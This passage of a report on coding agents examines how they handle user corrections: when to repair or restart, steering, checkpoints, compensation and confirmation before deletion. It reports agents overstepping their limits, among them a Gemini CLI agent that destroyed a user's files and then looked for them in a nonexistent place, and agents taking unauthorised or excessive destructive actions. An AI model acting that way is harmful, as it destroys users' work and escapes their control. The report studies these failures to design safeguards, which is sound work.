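
The threshold matters because damage spreads further in some plans than in others. If one action fails at random, the average number that need checking is:

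*1 + (pairs in which one action depends on the other ÷ number of actions)*

If five actions are independent, no pair has one action depending on the other, so only the broken action needs checking. If each action after the first depends on the one before, all ten pairs are dependent, directly or indirectly. The broken action and every later one then need checking, which averages three actions. In the order service, the documentation depends on the reply format but the date function doesn't, so correcting the reply format leaves the date function unchanged.

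The model also includes a penalty for each changed action, because other people may have approved the old plan or built on it. Suppose a new plan takes two minutes to produce, while a repair takes five and gives a result that is worse by the equivalent of another five. The repair is then eight minutes worse overall. With the distances from the earlier example, it changes four fewer actions than the new plan, so it is the better choice if each change takes more than two minutes of other people's time, for instance in review.

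As planning takes fewer resources, the penalty for changing a plan becomes the only reason to keep one. Tewari predicts that agents will rebuild their plans at nearly every disturbance unless their designers penalize changes. This resembles the complaint that agents rebuild too much, but the prediction comes from a model, and Tewari's numerical tests check the mathematics, not whether real agents behave this way. The model also covers only future actions, so it has no separate term for destroying finished work.

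In the model, each repair makes the plan slightly harder to change, so after enough corrections, starting again takes less work than another repair. Tewari acknowledges that this growing difficulty is an assumption, and repairs that also tidy the design could avoid it.

### The case for a fresh conversation

The best-known evidence for restarting the conversation is *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, the chat experiment mentioned earlier. The researchers split each of 600 complete instructions, for tasks such as writing a function or querying a database, into fragments. One task is to work out how long a boy will take to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long the boy will take, then supplies the other details one message at a time.

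Splitting the instruction lowered scores by an average of 39% across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations. When the user sent all the fragments in one message, models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording wasn't the main cause. Models tended to guess at missing details, give a full answer too early and keep relying on it even after the user supplied those details.

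The researchers also tried restating the information. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks.

| What the user sent | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the fragments in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One fragment per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One fragment per message, then a final message restating them all | 76.6 | 66.5 |
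| One new fragment per message, repeating all the earlier ones | 65.3 | 61.8 |

Restating everything at the end of the old conversation raised GPT-4o's score by 17.5 points, but giving it the same information in a fresh conversation raised the score by another 14.3 points, so the old conversation itself was hurting performance. The true effect may be larger, because the researchers scored each split conversation on its best answer, while a fresh conversation had only one attempt. They advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation.

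Newer models still have the weakness to a lesser degree. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a rerun in which the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, and to between 10% and 20% for some models on Python tasks. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports losses of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for GPT-4o in a similar test. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026), ten models that could search a collection of documents lost an average of 11.7% when a question arrived in pieces.

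The weakness may not be permanent. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a training method that recovered 75–100% of the loss on maths problems. OpenAI has also replaced GPT-5.6 Luna since these tests, so the current size of the effect is uncertain.

These experiments only partly resemble corrections, because the simulated user adds details but never withdraws one. Philippe Laban, who led the original study, suspects that users who change their minds would cause larger losses. There were also no files to preserve, so starting again destroyed nothing. The results support restarting the conversation but offer little evidence about whether to restart the work.

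### What a fresh conversation loses

To test the effect of the model's own earlier replies, Li and colleagues replayed finished conversations with the same user messages but replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Chance probably explains some of the changes in both directions, because repeated runs didn't always agree. Replacing the replies with filler of the same length had almost the same average effect, so the benefit didn't come simply from a shorter context.

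Removing the replies rescued about half of the failed conversations and spoiled about 15% of the successful ones. This supports starting a new conversation when the current one is going badly, but not after every correction.

The effect also varied by task. Scores rose by 22.3 points when the model had to call functions correctly, but fell by 13.3 points when it had to write code. Coding scores probably fell because the model's earlier drafts existed only in the conversation, so removing its replies also removed the code. A coding agent would still have its files and might lose less.

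An option between repairing the work and starting again is to carry over a short summary. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced each earlier reply in real chats with one sentence. A judge model often rated the new answers at least as good as those written with the full history. Deleting the whole history, including the user's messages, made the answers much worse.

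In one of their examples, an old assumption survived a correction. A user had asked for code that groups data using UMAP, a method for drawing complex data as a map of points, and later wrote, "use t-SNE instead", which is a different method. The message didn't mention how to measure distance. With its earlier reply in context, the model copied UMAP's distance measure into the new code, where it caused a bug. Without that reply, the model wrote correct code.

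Files don't preserve everything from a conversation. In the order service, a new model couldn't learn from them that the shared database has an extra index, or that the developer had said to leave the tests alone. The summaries that harnesses write often omit limits like the one on the tests, as the recorded sessions showed, and a summary written for a new conversation could omit them too. A useful handover note would therefore list the requirements, the limits, the reasons for unusual choices and any finished steps outside the files. The user should check the note before sending it, because a model that has misunderstood the task may include its misunderstanding.

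### A rule for choosing

Whether to repair the work or start again depends on how much of it is still valid, how long it would take to find the valid part, how likely it is that an old assumption is hidden in it, and whether anyone could reverse a deletion.

Repairing costs the time to sort the valid work from the invalid, the time to replace the invalid part, and the expected cost of any old assumption that goes unnoticed. Restarting costs the time to make everything again, plus the expected cost of deleting something nobody can restore. A restart also has to replace the invalid part, so that cost cancels out. Repair is the better choice when:

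*cost of finding the valid work + expected cost of hidden assumptions < cost of remaking the valid work + expected cost of irreversible deletion*

The effort of remaking work includes the user's time to review it, which may be most of the effort when an agent writes the code. Nobody has tested this rule on agents, and its inputs are estimates, so it is most useful when the two sides differ greatly. In Tewari's model, measuring the damage is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision, so the agent can skip a full audit if a quick look at the changes is enough to decide.

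The table applies the rule to two invented cases, each starting with a saved copy of every file. The first is "Keep the existing API". In the second, the developer says after ten rounds of changes that another company's system will now store the orders, so the filter has to run there. The agent's code relies throughout on querying the shop's own database.

| | "Keep the existing API" | Orders move to another system |
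|---|---|---|
| Time to make everything again | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Share still valid | 80% | 15% |
| Cost of finding the valid work | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Expected cost of hidden assumptions | 3 minutes (10% chance of losing 30) | 24 minutes (40% chance of losing 60) |
| Cost of remaking the valid work | 48 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Expected cost of irreversible deletion | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison | 8 is less than 48 | 44 is more than 9 |
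| Better choice | Repair | Restart |

In the first case, the developer should also keep the conversation, because the agent has made only one mistake and its context still records the index and the original reply format. If the agent then restores the wrapper or argues for it, the developer has more reason to start a new conversation.

In the second case, a new conversation makes sense too, because the old one contains ten rounds of code built on an assumption that is now false. The developer should carry over the requirements and any tests that describe behaviour customers still need, and restore the reworded error message from the saved copy.

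The second result depends on the saved copy. If the same files contained four hours of the developer's own uncommitted work and nobody had copied them, a 15% chance of losing that work would add 36 minutes to the expected time for restarting. That would bring the right-hand side to 45 minutes and make repair slightly better. Copying the files takes a few seconds and would make restarting the better choice again.

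## Software that preserves work when instructions change

Copying the files before a restart takes seconds, but a user who is busy correcting an agent may not think of it, so some software keeps copies automatically. Other designs deliver the correction sooner, undo actions outside the files or stop the agent before it deletes something. Most come with no measurement of how much work they save. The main measurement comes from an experiment with simulated tools, and its result doesn't transfer easily to code.

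### Delivering a correction to a running agent

Suppose the agent in the order service is running the tests when the developer types "Keep the existing API". VS Code offers three ways to send the message:

- "Add to Queue" holds it until the agent has finished its whole response. The agent may meanwhile rewrite the documentation to match the wrapped reply.
- "Steer with Message" lets the tests finish, ends the current response and then gives the model the message.
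- "Stop and Send" cancels the request and sends the message immediately.

Steering is the default in VS Code and, according to *Steer or queue follow-up messages*, in Replit, whereas GitHub's software for developers queues messages by default. The same message can therefore reach the model at different times in different products.

Steering is relevant to the second premise, that the agent changes course, because an agent that learns of a mistake sooner usually has less wrong work to remove. Steering also lets the running command finish, so no single command is cut off halfway, but a message can still arrive between two commands that belong together, such as deleting a file and re-creating it. Steering does not address the third premise, because the model still decides how much to discard.

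The drawback is that the user has to let the current action finish, even if it is harmful. The tianpan.co blog post *Mid-Flight Steering* describes a related problem, in which the correction arrives after the model has chosen a tool call but before the harness has started it, and the harness runs the call anyway. A harness could prevent this by checking for new messages just before each call. The post includes no measurements. GitHub warns that several steering messages in quick succession can make the agent's work worse, and suggests stopping the turn and starting fresh for a large change of direction. None of these companies' guides reports how much work steering saves.

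### When to steer, stop, follow up or go back

Microsoft's recovery guide for VS Code starts from what the user has noticed and recommends the least disruptive response. The options differ greatly in what they do to finished work:

| Situation | Recommended action | Effect on finished work |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is running, and its approach is safe but wrong | Steer | None |
| The agent is about to do something destructive | Stop | None |
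| The agent has finished, and most of the work is useful | Send a focused follow-up | None until the agent acts on it |
| An ambiguous earlier request misled the agent | Edit that request and resend it | Reverts file changes from that request onwards |
| Only certain pending edits are unwanted | Undo those edits | Reverts only those edits |
| Everything after a known point is unwanted | Restore a checkpoint | Returns affected files and the conversation to that point |
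| The user wants to compare another approach | Fork the conversation | None at first, but both attempts may share the same files |

In the order service, the developer could send "Keep the existing API" as a follow-up, and the date function would stay while the agent worked on the reply. If the developer instead added those words to the original request and resent it, VS Code would remove both the date function and the wrapped reply but leave the database index, and the agent would have to write the function again. A user who complains that a correction made the agent rebuild everything may therefore have chosen a command that removes earlier work.

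Microsoft recommends that a follow-up message describe the mismatch, the expected result, the limits of the correction and how to check it. It advises against "try again" and "fix it", which don't tell the agent what to change. A fuller message in the order service might be: "The mobile app can't read the new reply. Restore the plain list, leave the date function and the index alone, and run the API tests." This addresses the third premise by naming work that is still valid, and it takes a minute to type. The experiment in which a passage about permissions eliminated unauthorised actions gives some reason to expect such messages to help, but Microsoft hasn't published a test of its advice.

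### Cancelling the old plan on the server

Stopping a request doesn't instantly stop the machines that run the model. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA illustrate this in *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) with a coding agent that a user tells to keep the existing API. Their system, RETIRE, modifies vLLM, a program that runs language models on servers.

When a harness cancels a request, an ordinary server still delivers any text that the model has already generated and queued. In 18 trials, 170 tokens of abandoned output arrived after the cancellation. A replacement request may also have to wait if the server is partway through processing a long prompt. In one test, it waited 3.21 seconds for the server to reach a point where it could stop that work.

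Some of the old computation is still useful, though. As a model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results in what engineers call a KV cache, so that it needn't process the same text again. The old and revised prompts often begin with the same long passage, such as the project's code, and the cached results for that passage remain valid. RETIRE's rule is "revoke first, preserve second", which it carries out in five stages:

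1. **Advance.** The server gives the task a new version number and rejects any output that carries the old one, including text already in the queue.
2. **Fence.** It stops launching work for the old version and, at the next safe point, prevents that version from changing the cache.
3. **Align.** It compares the two prompts and finds the longest shared opening for which the cached results are complete and compatible.
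4. **Resume.** It starts the revised request from those results and processes only the remaining text.
5. **Reclaim.** It frees the old version's memory while the new version runs.

In one test, the revised prompt shared 90% of its text with the old one. An ordinary server that cancelled the request and recomputed everything took 1,127 milliseconds to produce the first new token, and RETIRE took 951. The median time saved across paired trials was 17.1%. Stopping the old work sooner saved 5.6% on its own, and reusing the cache saved 10.3%.

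That comparison somewhat overstates RETIRE's advantage, because vLLM can already reuse cached results without it. When the whole shared passage was still in the cache, RETIRE was 1–2% slower than ordinary vLLM with this feature on. But when other requests had pushed the passage out of the ordinary cache, RETIRE produced the first new token up to 6.87 times as fast once those requests had finished.

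Zhang and colleagues also replayed the timing of real interruptions from the busiest two minutes in a month of coding-agent records. The ordinary server delivered 40,499 obsolete tokens and produced output for only three of the nine final requests. RETIRE delivered no obsolete tokens, produced output for all nine and generated 5.53 times as much useful text per second. The prompts were artificial, so the replay tests how each server handles bursts of interruptions, not how well an agent completes its work.

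RETIRE preserves the model's cached computation but not the user's files, so it can't restore a folder that the old plan has already reset. Zhang and colleagues leave such actions to the agent's harness. The system mainly addresses the second premise, by keeping an abandoned plan from producing further output. That output could include a tool call that a poorly designed harness would run, but the researchers counted tokens and didn't measure lost work. Text generation slowed by only about 1% when nobody interrupted, but RETIRE has to be installed by whoever runs the model's servers.

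### Checkpoints and rewinding

A checkpoint is a saved state to which the user can return. In Claude Code, the sequence runs as follows:

1. The user sends a message, and the harness creates a checkpoint.
2. When the agent uses an editing tool, the harness saves the file's earlier content.
3. The user opens the rewind menu, picks an earlier message and chooses to restore the files, the conversation or both.
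4. The harness writes the saved content back, and the user sends a new message.

Restoring both the files and the conversation keeps the model's context consistent with its edits. If the user restores only the files, the context still describes code that no longer exists, and if the user restores only the conversation, the files contain code the model wrote that is missing from the context.

Rewinding returns files to an earlier state, so it can't undo one mistake and keep the changes that came after it. In an example from Claude Code's documentation for developers, the first message reorganises a file and the second adds tests. Returning to the second checkpoint removes the tests and keeps the reorganisation, but no checkpoint keeps the tests and removes the reorganisation. VS Code's "Undo" control for pending edits can reverse one change and leave later ones alone, but according to VS Code's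 *Review and revert agent changes*, it covers only edits that the agent made with supported tools.

Checkpoints also miss some changes that are less obvious than those made by shell commands or in outside systems. Anthropic says rewinding usually doesn't undo edits by subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts to do part of a job. It also skips files that link to, or share their contents with, files elsewhere. Claude Code keeps snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

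Restoring files also doesn't undo changes in programs that are already running. If a test server has loaded the wrapped reply format, it keeps that copy in memory after the file on disk is restored, and the next test may give a misleading result. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that restores files and program memory together to avoid this problem.

Restoring a checkpoint can also destroy the user's work. *Checkpoints and rewind*, the manual for Amazon's coding agent Kiro, warns that restoring a snapshot of a file erases any edits the user has made by hand since Kiro saved it. In the order service, restoring the snapshot would erase the developer's reworded error message along with the wrapped reply, even though the agent had left the message intact. Kiro could avoid this by saving the current file before restoring the old one, or by merging the two versions passage by passage.

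Checkpoints address the fifth premise by making some losses recoverable, but they don't make the agent discard less. Users have to spend time finding the right checkpoint and redoing any good work that came after it. None of the three manuals reports how much work rewinding recovers.

### A separate copy for the revised attempt

Another way to protect finished work is to try the correction in a separate folder. Git can attach a second working folder, called a worktree, to the same project. When the correction arrives, the user or harness creates a worktree from a chosen commit and starts the revised attempt there. The original folder stays as it was, and the user later compares the two versions and merges the better one.

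"Fork" and "branch" commands in agent software may copy the conversation without copying the files. Kiro's fork starts a new conversation from an earlier turn and leaves the files as they are, and Microsoft warns that a forked conversation in VS Code may share its folder with the original. Two agents could then edit the same file under different instructions. To keep both attempts safe, a user has to ask for separate files as well as a separate conversation.

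A new worktree starts from a commit, so it doesn't include uncommitted edits. The developer's reworded error message would be safe in the original folder but missing from the new attempt until someone copied it over. Both attempts would also use the same test database, so an agent that removed the index in one attempt would remove it for the other.

Separate copies address the third and fifth premises, because an agent can rebuild everything in the second folder without touching the first. But the user needs more disk space, may have to set up the project twice and has two versions to review. Neither Microsoft nor Kiro has published data on how much work separate copies save.

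### Going back only as far as the first conflict

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, tested a method that decides for itself how far to go back. They sort an agent's actions into four classes:

| Class | Example | What undoing it involves |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Reading a file | Nothing |
| Reversible | Creating a file | An exact inverse |
| Compensable | Sending an email, booking a ticket | A correction, or a cancellation with a fee |
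| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of some data | Nothing that works |

When a correction arrives, the method goes through the past compensable and irreversible actions in order, asking a language model whether each one still fits the new instructions. It stops at the first conflict and undoes or compensates for that action and everything after it. It then cuts the context back to just before that action and has the agent plan the rest.

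The researchers compared this with other responses in three kinds of simulated task: planning an event, arranging a trip and publishing a report. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3, and a separate instance of a DeepSeek model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the correction | Quality | Earlier actions discarded per run |
|---|---|---|
| Had the full instructions from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
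| Compensate for everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Go back to the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Go back to a fixed checkpoint | 2.96 | 3.35 |
| Add the message and carry on | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the message | 1.99 | 0 |

Going back to the first conflict discarded about a fifteenth as many actions as restarting, and the difference in quality between the two methods could easily be due to chance. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring a reduction in work lost after a mid-task correction. It bears on the third premise because the two methods were tested on the same corrections but discarded very different amounts of work.

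However, the test favoured the method, because each correction contradicted the agent's first compensable action and arrived immediately after it, leaving no later work to lose. In real use, the method would undo everything after the conflict, including unrelated valid work. Zhai and colleagues varied the timing in further runs that used a scripted stand-in for the language model. Later corrections raised the method's losses to about two actions and those of a restart to nearly eight. Many of the discarded actions were searches and other steps that changed nothing, so losing them only wasted time.

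For most coding work the method would make little difference, because it checks for conflicts only among compensable and irreversible actions, and file edits count as reversible. It would not flag the wrapped reply format, and the agent would carry on with "Keep the existing API" in its context. In the tasks where every available action was harmless or reversible, the method scored 3.70, the same as adding the message and carrying on, and a full restart scored 3.93.

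Preserving work did not save computing either. The method processed about 137,000 tokens per run, compared with 117,000 for a restart. With a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, it again discarded far fewer actions than a restart, but it scored 2.07 for quality while the restart scored 2.48. Ignoring the correction scored 2.08, so preserving work brought no visible benefit on that model.

### Compensating for actions outside the files

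Some actions can't be rolled back, but a second action can offset them. In 1987, database researchers proposed splitting a long process, which they called a "saga", into small steps, each paired with a compensating action that the system runs if a later step fails.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, apply the idea to agents. Their software works between the agent and its tools:

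1. It records every tool call in a log, along with the result.
2. If a call fails, it retries or looks for another tool that could do the job.
3. If that fails too, it works backwards through the log and runs the paired action for each completed call, such as cancelling a flight that the agent booked. It takes details like the confirmation number from the log.
4. It adds an account of what happened to the model's context, and the agent chooses its next action from there.

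In one test, the agent had to book flights for three people, and the researchers rigged the third booking to fail. To succeed, the agent then had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC did this in two of three runs. SagaLLM, an earlier system that has a language model plan the whole task in advance, did it in one, and agents with neither system never did. With the stronger GPT-5.4, every method failed all three times, so the evidence is thin.

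Compensation can itself become destructive. In a scheduling test with no limit on computing, SagaLLM replanned ten times and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, so its developers might have got a better result.

All these tests involved failed tools, not users who changed their minds. When RAC can't recover, it cancels everything in its log, which would undo too much for most corrections. A traveller who wanted a different hotel would also lose the flight. The design therefore addresses the fifth premise but could make the third worse unless someone adapts it to reverse only the affected steps. RAC also treats any action with no known compensation as having no side effects, which is wrong for a sent email.

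Compensation can leave a permanent loss. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) gives the example of a forfeited deposit and argues that in such cases the system should let the user decide what to do instead of rolling back. It can also be unclear whether there is anything to compensate. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message from an outside service doesn't prove that the action failed. An agent that sees an error after adding the database index should check whether the index exists before it tries to add or remove it.

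Relying on the agent to recover lost work may also be a mistake. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly recounts a case in which Google's Gemini CLI agent tried to create a folder, didn't notice that it had failed, and destroyed a user's files one by one by moving them to the missing folder. When the user asked it to undo this, it looked for the files in a place that had never existed. The account comes from a user's post that has since disappeared. Vanlightly recommends keeping logs, versioned data and read-only backups outside the agent's control, so that a person can recover the work even if the agent has lost track of it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run continuously, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back.

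### Confirmation before deletion

A harness can also stop a destructive action before it happens. When the model proposes a tool call, the harness compares it with a list of risky actions. If the call matches one, the harness waits for the user to approve or refuse it. In VS Code, users can mark files as sensitive, and the editor then shows them each proposed edit to those files before saving it.

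Deciding what belongs on the list is the difficult part. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions in advance by whether the system could compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group. In the order service, deleting the shared database would need approval, but adding an index wouldn't. Commands like `git restore` are harder to sort because they do no harm in a clean folder but destroy work in one with uncommitted edits, so the harness would have to check the folder first. A rule about edits to particular files also may not catch a shell command that deletes them.

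Confirmation addresses the third and fifth premises, since the user can refuse an excessive deletion before losing anything. But the user has to review each request while the agent waits, and may stop reading them after approving dozens of harmless ones. The best evidence that confirmation works is the earlier comparison, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped far less often in a harness that asks before continuing than in a permissive one. However, those harnesses also differed in other ways, and the runs contained no corrections.

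### Turning a correction into a lasting rule

Users often have to repeat a correction in the next task. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, built software that turns corrections into rules and checks the agent's later work against them:

1. After the user sends feedback, a background program decides whether it contains a lasting requirement and where that requirement applies. It discards instructions meant only for the current task.
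2. It compares the requirement with existing rules, then adds a rule or revises an old one.
3. Where possible, it writes a check that specifies what evidence to examine and what counts as a violation. It tries the check on invented examples before using it.
4. On later turns, the software gives the agent the relevant rules and checks its proposed actions, files and draft replies. It can block an action or ask for a revision.

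To find out whether checking matters, the researchers took 19 tasks from one person's past coding sessions and tested six models on 29 preferences the person had expressed.

| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory program | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with checking | 70.1% |

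The agents failed to follow nearly half the preferences even when given every rule. Adding explicit conditions and checks to the relevant rules raised compliance by 16 percentage points. Much of the problem was therefore in applying the rules rather than remembering them. The percentages come from one user and 29 preferences, so they could be quite different for other people.

A larger test with simulated users showed a similar pattern. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol broke a preference in every response when it had no memory of past corrections. That fell to 55.5% of responses when it was given the relevant rules as text, and to 39.2% with the full system. Its task scores hardly changed.

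TellOnce addresses the second premise across a series of tasks. It helps little with a correction the user has just made, because the background program makes new rules available only on later turns. It would probably also discard "Keep the existing API" unless the developer said that the rule applied to the whole project. The user pays for extra computing and may face a misread correction or a mistaken check. A rule such as "Never discard my uncommitted edits" could protect work if the software blocked commands that broke it, but Zhou and colleagues measured how often agents broke preferences and did not measure how much work was lost.
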